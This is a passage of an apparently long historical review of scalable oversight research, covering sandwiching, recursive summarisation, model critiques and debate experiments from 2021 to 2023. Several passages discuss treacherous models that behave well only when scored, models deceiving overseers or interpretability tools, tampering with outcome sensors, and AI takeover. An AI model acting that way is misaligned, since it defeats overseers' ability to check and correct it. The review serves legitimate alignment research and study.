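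Another proposal relied on hindsight. It is easier to see which shares rose over the past year than to predict which will rise over the next, so researchers could train one model on actual prices and another on the judgements of assisted analysts, then compare how well they do. Cotra wanted to use outcomes only as a check during research. She thought depending on them for training would be frightening, because a sufficiently capable system might interfere with the cameras and sensors used to measure results.

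More speculatively, she suggested looking inside the model. Researchers could develop tools that let professional Go players learn something new from AlphaGo Zero, and analysts could later use similar tools to judge whether a stock-picking model was really doing its best. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did something similar with chess. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered the game by playing against itself, and presented them to four leading grandmasters as example positions. All four became better at solving such positions, which is good evidence that experts can learn from a system that has surpassed them. But chess has a clear winner, so the researchers already knew that AlphaZero's training had brought out its ability. An analyst would be using the tools to find out whether this was true of a stock-picking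 model.

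## The first objections to practising on weaker models

Cotra circulated a draft among alignment researchers in early March 2021, and the published post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), includes a rough survey of their opinions. People who mainly worked with large neural networks liked the proposal most. Christiano thought it was one of the best kinds of alignment research that large numbers of people could do, though he considered theory a better use of his own time. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, apparently saw it as a reasonable default for people without a better idea, but believed he had a better idea himself.

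Few of the critics simply wanted to wait for better models. Several of their objections would apply as much to an experiment in 2030 as to one in 2021.

### Models that behave well only in training

Cotra first answered the objection that the treacherous turn, and with it the hardest part of alignment, would appear only in a model clever enough to know it was in training. GPT-3 might have given better medical advice than a crowdworker, but there was little reason to suspect it of planning such a turn. Overseers who learned to get good advice from GPT-3 would have practised on a model that was not trying to deceive them, and their method might fail on one that was.

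Cotra replied partly that only some of the theoretical work on alignment aimed directly at treachery, that it was unclear whether that work would succeed, and that most other safety research didn't address the problem. This is a fair defence against rival uses of the same money, but it doesn't show that practice on GPT-3 would help. More directly, she hoped that milder treachery would come first, which would also give theorists real cases to explain. By 2026 there was some evidence of models hiding their reasoning. She also thought that a good deal of the risk came from more ordinary failures, such as rewarding a model for the wrong thing, and that practice would help with those in any case.

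The hope for milder forms depends on a gap between the first useful models and the first treacherous ones. One reader tried to argue in the comments under the post that there must be such a gap. A network that only gives good advice should be smaller than one that also plans a betrayal, because it has less to do. As models grow, there should then be a period when they are worth practising on but can't yet betray anyone. The reader guessed that this period would last for three or more generations of GPT models, and concluded that researchers should hurry because the same experiments would be dangerous later.

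Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that nobody had proved this. Someone had already constructed an example in which the smallest network for a task was malign. Another result showed that, under certain assumptions, the smallest solution to some natural tasks behaves deceptively. So the gap isn't guaranteed. But these results concern the smallest possible networks, and they are weak evidence about whether the networks people actually train will become useful before they become treacherous.

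The risk of treachery is partly an objection to experimenting now, since early models may lack the trait that matters most. But by the time models have that trait, the experiments will be dangerous. Treachery is also an objection to the whole approach, because a model that can tell when people are scoring it could pass a sandwiching test, now or later, without being safe to use.

In 2022, Cotra argued that naive training on human feedback would probably end in an AI takeover, but she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching as a way to test oversight methods. She thought carefully constructed versions of debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling (in which AI assistants help people judge the next system) might make a significant difference. She did not claim that any of them would withstand a treacherous model.

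### Working on the model from outside

In her draft, Cotra guessed that most MIRI researchers considered this sort of work very unpromising or even harmful, partly because of the treachery objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought that description unfair, and in the published post she instead credits him with "cautious relative optimism". He and his colleague Evan Hubinger had commented on the draft, and their main criticism was about something else.

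Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 contained a great deal of medical knowledge. But nobody knew where in the network that knowledge was, or how to make GPT-3 use it rather than the other patterns it had learned. Cotra proposed to address this from outside, with better feedback. Yudkowsky had more hope for almost any method of examining the network's internals. Researchers who work only from outside can see that the answers have improved, but not whether the model is now using its medical knowledge or has merely learned to give answers that raters like. He expected everyone to die if AI systems were still this opaque when they became superhuman.

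Tools for reading a model's internal reasoning might also help with treachery, though the researchers disagreed about how. Yudkowsky compared them to warning lights. He thought they would keep working for longer than checks on behaviour, because a model would need to be more capable to hide its thoughts than to fool people through its behaviour, but that developers in a race might ignore them. Hubinger thought that once a model was trying to trick the tools, the situation was already lost. He wanted to use them earlier, to design training that never produced such a model. Shah added that overseers who could see how a model reasoned could reward it for reaching the right answer for the right reason.

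Cotra worried that a model rewarded according to the tools' results would learn to look good to the tools. Hubinger thought people could manage that risk. He argued that the training procedure is fairly dumb, so a careful overseer can avoid being tricked by it more easily than by a deceptive model. Cotra also doubted that existing methods, which resembled neuroscience, would work when a model used concepts that people lacked. She still accepted the main point and restated the problem so that it depended less on human feedback.

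Hubinger's second complaint was about the choice of tasks. He would rather have someone try to make GPT-3 truthful than good at medical advice, because so much of the work on medical advice would be specific to medicine. A team that had to deliver something useful would also be less free to try different techniques. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check on whether the researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the work of turning a model into a product. She feared that a call for honest models would mostly lead people to correct errors that anyone could spot. Hubinger hadn't considered that and found it persuasive. Both liked the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues as an example, since it had used a task to learn something general. Hubinger still expected the proposal to attract a lot of useless engineering.

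Despite these objections, Yudkowsky and Hubinger wanted people to start working on GPT-3 straight away. Yudkowsky said that if a proposal as good as the summarisation study couldn't get money elsewhere, MIRI might fund it. But he didn't want the call for proposals to prescribe a solution, because he estimated that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work very well.

Yudkowsky saw sandwiching as a separate, more ambitious project, and he partly approved of it. He said the important problem is how to use a system that searches for good answers without it finding answers that fool you. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easily fooled, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it worked.

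He attached three conditions. The system must be too weak to fool the expert checkers as well, it must not anticipate that they exist, and researchers must not try too many times. A team that tests fifty methods and keeps the one the experts approve has partly selected for methods that fool them. The first condition favours starting early, because the check works only while there are still people the system can't fool.

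Yudkowsky was much less comfortable with Cotra's suggestion that methods which work below expert level might keep working above it. He asked whether the system in the experiment was too weak to model human psychology in detail, whether the researchers applied only a little optimisation, and whether the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. A powerful system might break all of these conditions, the last one by changing the world it operates in. He wanted researchers to list about five such conditions in every paper. This advice applies equally to experiments with much stronger models.

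### A client and a lawyer

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, worried that even without deliberate deception by a model, researchers who measure success only by human judgement would get work that looks good to people, whether or not it is good. He expected projects of this kind to be useless at best, but also to produce the most impressive demonstrations, since the investors and engineers in the audience would be relying on human judgement too.

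Sandwiching uses outside experts, who can catch this failure, and Wentworth thought it was the most promising idea in the post. But he thought there was an 80% chance that, without major theoretical progress, nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that carried over from one subject to another. He still considered the experiments worthwhile because failed attempts might lead to some of that progress. Cotra thought he might be right that theory was needed, and she agreed that the experiments were worth trying.

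Cotra argued that machine learning researchers would be more impressed by a successful sandwiching experiment than by ordinary training on feedback. Wentworth replied that looking impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, so if nobody solved this one, the most admired results would come from researchers who had quietly avoided it. Cotra said this depended on the problem being too hard for anyone to solve, which she did not expect. She thought so few people had worked on it that it could be anywhere from pretty easy to very hard.

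About 20 months later, another commenter found that very little sandwiching work had been done, while a small industry had grown up around using RLHF to make language models do various things. Wentworth had predicted something like this. But this outcome isn't evidence that the problem is hard, because hardly anyone had tried to solve it.

Wentworth thought ordinary business already provided plenty of evidence. Suppose a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but knows little law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. In this analogy, the owner is the non-expert, the lawyer is GPT-3, and a business owner who is also trained in contract law stands in for the experts. Although people have been hiring lawyers for centuries, Wentworth still expected the legally trained owner to end up with a much better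 contract. He had seen the same thing first-hand with product designers who couldn't code and with mortgage customers who didn't understand mortgages, even when the salesman meant well.

The analogy is good evidence that goodwill and conversation don't close the whole gap, but weaker evidence that nothing will. An owner with a lawyer presumably gets a better contract than an owner without one, and a sandwiching experiment would count that as progress. Part of the trouble in Wentworth's example is that the lawyer can't tell what the owner wants, whereas a patient's aims are often fairly clear. A client also can't rerun the same lawyer a thousand times, retrain them on the results or set copies of them against each other, as researchers can with a model. Cotra was hoping for tools like these, though in 2021 nobody had shown that they would be enough.

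Shah replied that the owner could have longer to think. An owner who spent a year studying the relevant law might do as well as one who already knew it. That is impractical for a contract, but iterated amplification was supposed to replace one person's long study with many copies of an assistant. Wentworth objected that this was more like an enormous bureaucracy, in which everyone thinks for a short time and passes the result upwards.

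A defender of the idea gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. One person with unlimited time would visit every neighbourhood in every city and consider factors such as safety, price and walkability. Clones of that person could instead each study one feature of one neighbourhood, while other clones combined their reports and compared the neighbourhoods in pairs. House-hunting is easy to divide this way, but it is less obvious that learning contract law is. Shah conceded that he had been speaking loosely. He said the argument required only that a large team of non-experts be as capable as an expert, not that a bureaucracy resemble one person thinking for a long time. Wentworth found that clearer. The two sides agreed on what would have to be true, but the exchange ended without evidence about whether it was.

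A stronger model would not answer Wentworth's objection, which is to the approach itself. It would be like a more skilled lawyer whose client is no better at reading contracts. Another reader thought theory should come first, because working out the details of a method before knowing which method to build was at best unproductive, especially if time was short. The reader also worried that experiments would draw in all the newcomers, because they lead to jobs and recognition more easily than theory does. Cotra had counted that appeal as an advantage.

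Another doubt was whether experts' answers could serve as ground truth on moral questions. Cotra did not think that moral advice obviously needed theoretical progress that medical advice didn't. She argued that the important difference between tasks is how hard it is for the evaluators to tell what is going on, whether or not the task involves morality. A reader responded that if crowdworkers mostly oppose abortion and the chosen experts mostly support it, a method that gets the crowdworkers to train a model with the experts' opinions has not obviously succeeded. Cotra's argument works where experts know something that others don't, but not where the two groups simply value different things. In that case, the experts' answers can't serve as ground truth, now or later.

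### Whether GPT-3 had the knowledge

Demski supported the proposal but asked how accurate GPT-3's internal picture of medicine was. At one extreme, the picture might be fairly accurate but distorted in its answers to imitate a particular internet user, in which case better training could remove the distortion. At the other extreme, GPT-3 might have learned only what people tend to write about illness, without any internal distinction between good advice and nonsense. Attempts to elicit the truth from the model would then fail, and someone would have to supply it from outside. Demski guessed that GPT-3 was somewhere in between.

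An early failure could be due to the oversight method or to the model's limits, and the score alone doesn't show which. Suppose laypeople get 40 of 100 medical questions right unaided and 45 with GPT-3 and a new oversight method. If GPT-3 could have reached 80 with the best possible training, the method gained only 5 of the 40 available points and is probably a poor one. If GPT-3 could have reached only 46, the method gained 5 of the 6 available points and may be excellent.

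In Cotra's design, experts train the model first, which gives an estimate of that upper limit. But the experts may add knowledge to the model as well as draw it out. One reader worried that this would make the whole problem too easy, since anyone who wanted expert medical advice from GPT-3 could train it on a large collection of such advice. If doctors raise the model to 80 by teaching it medicine, laypeople will seem to have failed to extract knowledge that the original model never had. Cotra replied that imitating experts would not be enough where a model could do better than the people demonstrating the task. That is true, but in a sandwiching experiment the doctors do know more than the model. Researchers would need to use few training examples from the doctors, or test the model on illnesses that the examples didn't cover.

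Another commenter suggested how GPT-3 might have learned something that doctors didn't know. The severity of a drug's side effects might depend on about 15 facts about the patient, combined in a way too complicated for a person to work out but simple for a network. GPT-3 had read many patients' posts about their side effects, so it might have learned the pattern. Demski thought this possible, but wasn't sure that extracting it would count as success. Getting GPT-3 to tell us something it has learned but leaves out because it isn't trying to help is alignment work. Researchers who have to infer the pattern from statistics on how GPT-3 imitates patients are using it as a database.

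Demski expected RLHF, with people rating GPT-3's answers for general helpfulness, to bring out some hidden knowledge. Demski saw no reason for it to fail or for medicine to be special. If GPT-3 had hidden competence in medicine, it probably had similar competence in at least half of all professions as common as physicist. By the same reasoning, failure in one subject would be some evidence that the model was too weak for sandwiching in others.

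Waiting would help with Demski's problem more than with Wentworth's, since a later model is more likely to have the knowledge, but researchers still wouldn't know when a model had enough. To avoid this uncertainty, another reader proposed building small artificial models that contained known information and trying to extract it, at a fraction of the cost. If the method failed, researchers would know that the information had been there. Cotra agreed that such models were sometimes worth using, but expected results from large models to be more likely to hold for superintelligent systems, because a solution might depend on details of how large models behave.

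## The first trials with weak models, 2021 to 2022

In the twenty months after Cotra's post, researchers at OpenAI, New York University, Anthropic and elsewhere published at least five experiments on overseeing work that people could not easily check. In the first four, the overseers lacked time or care more than they lacked expertise. Only the fifth followed the sandwiching design, but it left out the experts.

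### Books the raters had not read

A labeller can check a summary of a Reddit post in a few minutes, but checking a summary of a novel requires reading the novel, which took OpenAI's labellers more than 12 hours on average. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels using ratings from people who had not read them.

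Software cut each book into roughly 200 passages of about 450 words, and the model summarised each one. The software then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary was left, usually after three such rounds. People rated the model's work at each level, but they compared each summary only with the short text the model had just read. Reading and summarising a whole book would have taken them more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

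This nearly met Cotra's condition that human work should not grow much with the size of the task. A longer book gives the model more passages to summarize, but people need to rate only a sample of its work. A model trained on ratings of just the opening of each book (about a dozen passages and the summary that joined them) did about as well on whole books as one trained on ratings of every level of summary.

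To test the models, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training text. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries out of seven. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored six for a little over 5% of its summaries and five for a little over 15%. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that six was about the average for a summary written by a person. Most of the model's summaries were much worse, and many read like lists of events.

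Some mistakes came from splitting up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Mistakes like this carried into later rounds because raters at the next level could not catch them: a faithful summary of a mistaken summary counted as good work.

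The team wanted raters to be able to go back to the book when something looked wrong, using the model's summaries as an aid. They settled for the simpler version partly because GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Later models can take in a whole novel, so part of this design responded to a limit that soon disappeared.

The team also learned things that depended less on GPT-3. Labellers could compare summaries about three times as fast as they could write them, and once the model was reasonably good, comparisons improved it more than written summaries did. The team wished they had started with shorter passages, where they might have seen progress much sooner. The final round of training on whole books made the largest model noticeably worse. The team never found out why and could not rule out a bug.

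OpenAI announced the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, as the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. A member of the team was more reserved in the Alignment Forum comments on the announcement, calling it a first experiment in recursive oversight, in which people supervise a model with help from models they have already supervised. The commenter thought that, in retrospect, the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of dividing the work. For example, if a new character turns up in the second chapter, a model that has read the first chapter could explain who the character is.

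The same commenter conceded part of the case for waiting, writing that it is hard to practise overseeing superhuman systems "while all of our systems are subhuman on most axes". The commenter still thought the work should start, because most concrete plans for overseeing powerful models depend on recursive oversight and nobody knew how errors would spread through it.

### Critiques from large and small models

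OpenAI's next experiment used the model to find faults in summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as its setting. In one example, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

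For each summary, one labeller worked alone and another saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labellers working alone, and gave those summaries lower marks.

That could mean that people accept whatever criticism they are shown. To check, the researchers had labellers write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. In one, soldiers come for a girl's mother, but in the original text they came for her father. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, with a standard error of about five points on each figure. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written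 without it, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the others.

This is decent evidence that a model can make people more careful, but much weaker evidence about supervising a model that knows more than they do. The labellers could do the task by themselves in about ten minutes, and the model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of labellers, so it mostly pointed out flaws that one of them might have noticed with more care. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones.

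OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) compared five models of different ability and found that the more capable ones wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. It also reported that scale improved the critiques more than the summaries. When the models revised their summaries, the large ones improved them and the small ones made little or no difference. These results bear on when to run such experiments, because a team with access only to the small models might well have concluded that self-criticism was useless.

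Saunders and colleagues thought that models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work, and concluded that oversight experiments were now possible with existing models. They had no strong reason to think the improvement with size was fundamental, and it was less consistent on artificial tasks, such as finding the wrong digit in a sum. OpenAI later built on the idea with a much stronger model. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed ChatGPT's code with a model's critiques outperformed people without them 60% of the time.

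The 2022 team had first tried a different experiment and dropped it. Labellers chose the better of two summaries, and the combined choice of five unassisted people served as the ground truth. Human-written critiques made a single labeller significantly more accurate. The model's critiques helped a little, but the effect was too small to distinguish from noise. These results separate the two explanations for a failure that Demski had worried about. Critiques as a method could improve these judgements, but the model's critiques were not yet good enough to show it without far more data.

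The experiment also gave some evidence on Demski's other question, whether models know things they don't tell us. The researchers had the model write two summaries, then compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model rated each summary for flaws without explaining itself. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. Using the unexplained ratings led to better choices than using the critiques, and the difference did not shrink with larger models. So the models could apparently detect problems they could not or did not put into words. But some of this knowledge may have been of little use to an overseer. A model might have recognised the style of a labeller who tended to write poor summaries, without finding any particular fault.

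### Arguments written by people

Saunders and colleagues also ran a small simulation of debate, in which the model judged a summary by whether its best critique seemed valid. This method was worse than the model's direct rating at telling honest summaries from misleading ones. They noted that debate might still start working with larger models. One can always say this about a negative result with a weak model, but it is much harder to say when people write the arguments.

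For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through a freelancing site. The writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, from a set of reading tests called QuALITY. For each question, they argued for one of two answers in no more than 500 characters and picked up to three short quotations as evidence. Whenever a judge chose their answer, they earned a bonus of ten cents if it was correct and fifty if it was wrong, because arguing for a wrong answer is harder.

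The judges, 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds with the story, far too little to read it. Some had only the story, some also had both writers' quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, their accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions, though the quotations made more difference on some. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it.

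Whether debate failed here depends on whether the quotations count as part of it. The writers on both sides supplied them, and judges who saw the quotations and arguments together still did better than judges who had only the story. The persuasive prose itself failed. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them, often after a convincing one had misled them.

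The writers had also worked separately, so neither could point out flaws in the other's case. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was the problem and tested it six months later. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired ten more writers to reply to the original arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 from a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer if they were unsure.

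Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly when they had the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also had the first round of arguments, and 72.2% when they had the replies as well. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain more often, about 13% to 14% of answers were wrong whether or not the judges saw arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

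Weak writing does not seem to explain this. The researchers graded a sample of the arguments by whether a more convincing one was possible, and every type averaged more than seven out of ten. Most of the replies addressed the argument they were supposed to answer. A weak model cannot explain the result either, because people wrote everything. Waiting for a model that could write as well as these freelancers would presumably have led to the same result.

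The format and the questions could still explain why the arguments did not help the judges. The judges could not ask the writers anything, a restriction that Irving and Askell had lifted after their own debate failed. Some questions, such as those about the mood of a story, had two partly defensible answers, so there was no clear falsehood to expose. The judges could also look up some of the evidence themselves, which left less for an argument to add. Parrish and colleagues thought debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

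A second round of argument was probably not what the early debates lacked. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, and became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. The earlier result is therefore good evidence against that particular format, but a poor guide to debate between trained models.

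### The first sandwiching experiment

In late 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic described sandwiching as "as-yet-untested" and ran a simplified version of it. They were not sure that any existing combination of task and model would suit the design.

Their model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained by RLHF to be helpful. They tried it on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, consists largely of questions from practice exams for school pupils, university students and professionals, in subjects such as law and sociology. The second, QuALITY, is a reading test that Parrish and colleagues had used and that later debate experiments would also use. Its stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so the researchers limited participants to five minutes.

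A data-labelling company recruited ten participants, five for each test. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any improvement from practice would have made the assistant look less useful. They could not search the web. The assistant received a question only if the participant typed it in. Participants could clear the conversation with a reset button, which was useful because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. They also stated how confident they were in each answer.

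Bowman and colleagues argued that they lost little by having participants talk to the model without retraining it, because if people could reliably get good answers through conversation, those answers could later be used to train the model.

Replacing the experts with known answers had a more serious drawback. Without an expert-trained version of the model, nobody could tell whether the participants had drawn out most of the assistant's knowledge or only a small part of it. Participants did improve on the assistant's answers, and the researchers took this as preliminary evidence that it was misaligned to some degree, meaning that it had abilities it did not use when simply asked. They described their other evidence for this misalignment as relatively weak.

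The scores were as follows. A pooled answer is a vote among four participants that gives more weight to the more confident ones.

| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people, pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five solved questions | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
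| One person with the model, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the "best of 20" row, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences chose the best version, and the first model then used that version to answer. On MMLU, the prompt also began with five solved questions.

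On MMLU, individual participants using the assistant closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts. Copying the answers of the model's best variant, which scored 65.6%, would have closed 26%. The participants covered 40% of the distance between that variant's score and the experts' score. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 37%. These figures are approximate because the expert score for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

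Luck alone does not explain the result. The pooled MMLU score of 78% has a margin of error of about eight points with 100 questions, and it was more than 12 points above the model's best score on its own. All eight participants included in the results scored above 71% with the assistant.

### How little room there was

On MMLU the model was hardly better than the people overseeing it. It scored 57.2% when asked directly, the same as the average participant working alone. Its best variant reached 65.6%, while the four participants' pooled answer reached 66.0%. That variant was also given five solved questions, which amounted to a little help from the experts the design was supposed to exclude.

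Even this result depended on which participants were counted. One of the five MMLU participants scored 84% without help, and Bowman and colleagues excluded that person because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. With all five included, the average would have been about 63%, clearly above the 57.2% that the model scored when asked directly. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five QuALITY participants, who scored 89% in the time allowed. They could not rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading.

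The exclusions are defensible, since the experiment is about overseers who can't already beat the model. But they also remove the people the assistant was least likely to help, as the researchers acknowledged, and two out of ten is a large share.

The gap on QuALITY was wider but largely artificial. People who have time to read the story answer about 93.5% of the questions correctly, far more than the model. The model outperformed the participants only because the five-minute limit reduced their accuracy to 48.6%. Its advantage was reading 5,000 words almost instantly. That advantage is real, and people will probably face it with future systems, but the participants could have removed it by reading for another 20 minutes.

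On MMLU, the participants and the model tied in total score but got different questions wrong, so they could still score higher together. Participants learned to trust the model's facts and to doubt its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They would ask it for definitions and then work out the answer themselves, or ask it separately whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation each time. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that the quotations were real.

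These look like sensible habits for an overseer, and they explain how two parties who each scored 57.2% could reach 75.4% together. They also make the result harder to interpret. A participant who did a calculation that the assistant could not do was making up for its inability, not drawing out knowledge it had not shown. Some of the improvement therefore came from ordinary teamwork, which is less relevant to supervising a model that is better than people at nearly every part of the task.

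### Confident mistakes

Participants were much more confident when they had the assistant. On QuALITY, their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%. On MMLU, it rose from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy rose to only 75%.

The pooled answers were worse in this respect. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed. It was right on only 81% of those, so about 16 of its 22 wrong answers had 99% confidence. On QuALITY, about 11 of the 14 wrong answers did too. If a supervisor had sent only the doubtful answers to an expert, the expert would not have seen most of the mistakes.

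In one published conversation, a participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant questioned the assistant carefully, first asking about the experiment in general and then, in fresh conversations, asking whether each of two options was true or false. The assistant rejected both. In one reply it said that groups with democratic leaders had been the most productive, and in another it ranked "participative" leadership above both democratic and authoritarian leadership. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian. Both replies were wrong, and although they contradicted each other, someone who doesn't know the experiment has no good way to tell which, if either, to believe.

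The assistant was not trying to deceive anyone, but a debater assigned to argue for the wrong answer would have been. Bowman and colleagues thought this made debate a good fit for sandwiching, because even a well-behaved model would give the overseers a realistic challenge.

Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not. The researchers allowed this so that participants could learn which strategies worked and try more of them. Seeing the answers seems to have taught them little, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first half of the assisted questions and the second. But it spared them the hardest part of the job, which is deciding, without seeing any correct answers, when a method has become reliable enough to use.

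Bowman and colleagues called their chat method a trivial baseline and did not compare it with debate or any other method. They mainly claimed that researchers could now test oversight methods productively on existing question sets, and they urged others to try more ambitious methods. The experiment supports this claim, but the model had only just become good enough for the test on MMLU, and later models would soon be too good for it.

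## Debates with human stand-ins and the case for waiting, 2023

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues were encouraged that researchers could study oversight with existing models. But when groups at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, where Bowman held positions, turned to debate, they found that their models argued badly. The case for waiting developed in their work over the following year, mostly in explanations of weak results and remarks about experiments that would have to come later.

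### Students in place of models

The NYU group ran its main debates with people. At the start of 2023, language models could only just answer questions about long stories. Bowman (2023) said in a December talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that the models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting" as debaters.

Michael and colleagues hired 12 undergraduates from the university's competitive debate team, who took turns debating and judging with six researchers and a master's student. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Parrish and colleagues had used. Parrish's judges could skim the story, but they could not ask questions and saw at most one reply from each side. The new judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop, so a debater could never count on having the last word.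 Because all these rules changed together, nobody can say which change mattered most.

In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of them could be quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge then stated how likely each answer was, and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judges competed on this score:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

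A judge who continues twice and ends up 80% sure of an answer scores −0.42 if it is right and −2.42 if it is wrong, so the scoring heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer. A judge who answers 50% without hearing any arguments always scores −1.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In roughly half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

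This is moderate evidence that debate is better than consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the real advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers also didn't add consultancy until June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

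One critic called the result negligible. It was the only significant difference in accuracy that the study reported between its four settings, and the critic doubted that the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. One of the researchers replied that they had not, but that they had expected this difference from the outset. The researcher added that the samples were bound to be small because each debate took about two hours of people's time.

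The project took nearly a year, from the first pilots in autumn 2022 to the final results. Students came in for several hours a week over several months. Even so, Bowman estimated that judges confidently picked the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, and concluded that there was no easy way left to make the method robust.

### GPT-4 in the same seats

In July 2023 the group added GPT-4 to its platform as a debater and consultant, with people still judging. The percentages below show how often the judges were right.

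| | GPT-4 arguing | People arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 78% | 84% |
| Consultancy | 80% | 74% |

GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used, compared with 3% for people. It was also less effective at deceiving judges than people were. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, while human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. On average, judges scored worse than −1 in every setting except human debate, so they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start.

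If skill explains the difference between the columns, better arguers make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. A team that could test only GPT-4 would have seen no reason to prefer debate, even though debate might be the better method for later models. This is the strongest result from 2023 in favor of waiting.

But the table has only two levels of skill, and the margin of error on the GPT-4 comparison is about 12 points, more than debate's whole advantage among people. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may be why it was so bad at lying.

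Michael and colleagues also suggested that they had not worked hard enough on GPT-4's instructions. This was probably partly right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* showed leading models debating well by February 2024, and Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, credited appropriate prompting, though that work also used a newer version of GPT-4. Researchers can improve a prompt without waiting for a better model.

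### Claude 2 and the single argument

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) asked whether models at the level of Claude 2, released that year, were good enough for research on debate. Radhakrishnan reported that in Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds. The new design therefore had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other's and try to anticipate the most obvious objections. Another copy of Claude 2, which could not see the passage being debated, read both arguments and chose an answer.

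In one example, the passage was about whether an American president could hide an affair, and the question asked for the most foolproof plan. The honest debater quoted a scheme involving an aide in the adjoining hotel room. Its opponent had to argue for getting the first lady's permission, and quoted the passage's warnings about the risks of secrecy. The honest debater pointed out that the passage contained no direct evidence for the permission plan, but it could not respond to its opponent's argument without having seen it.

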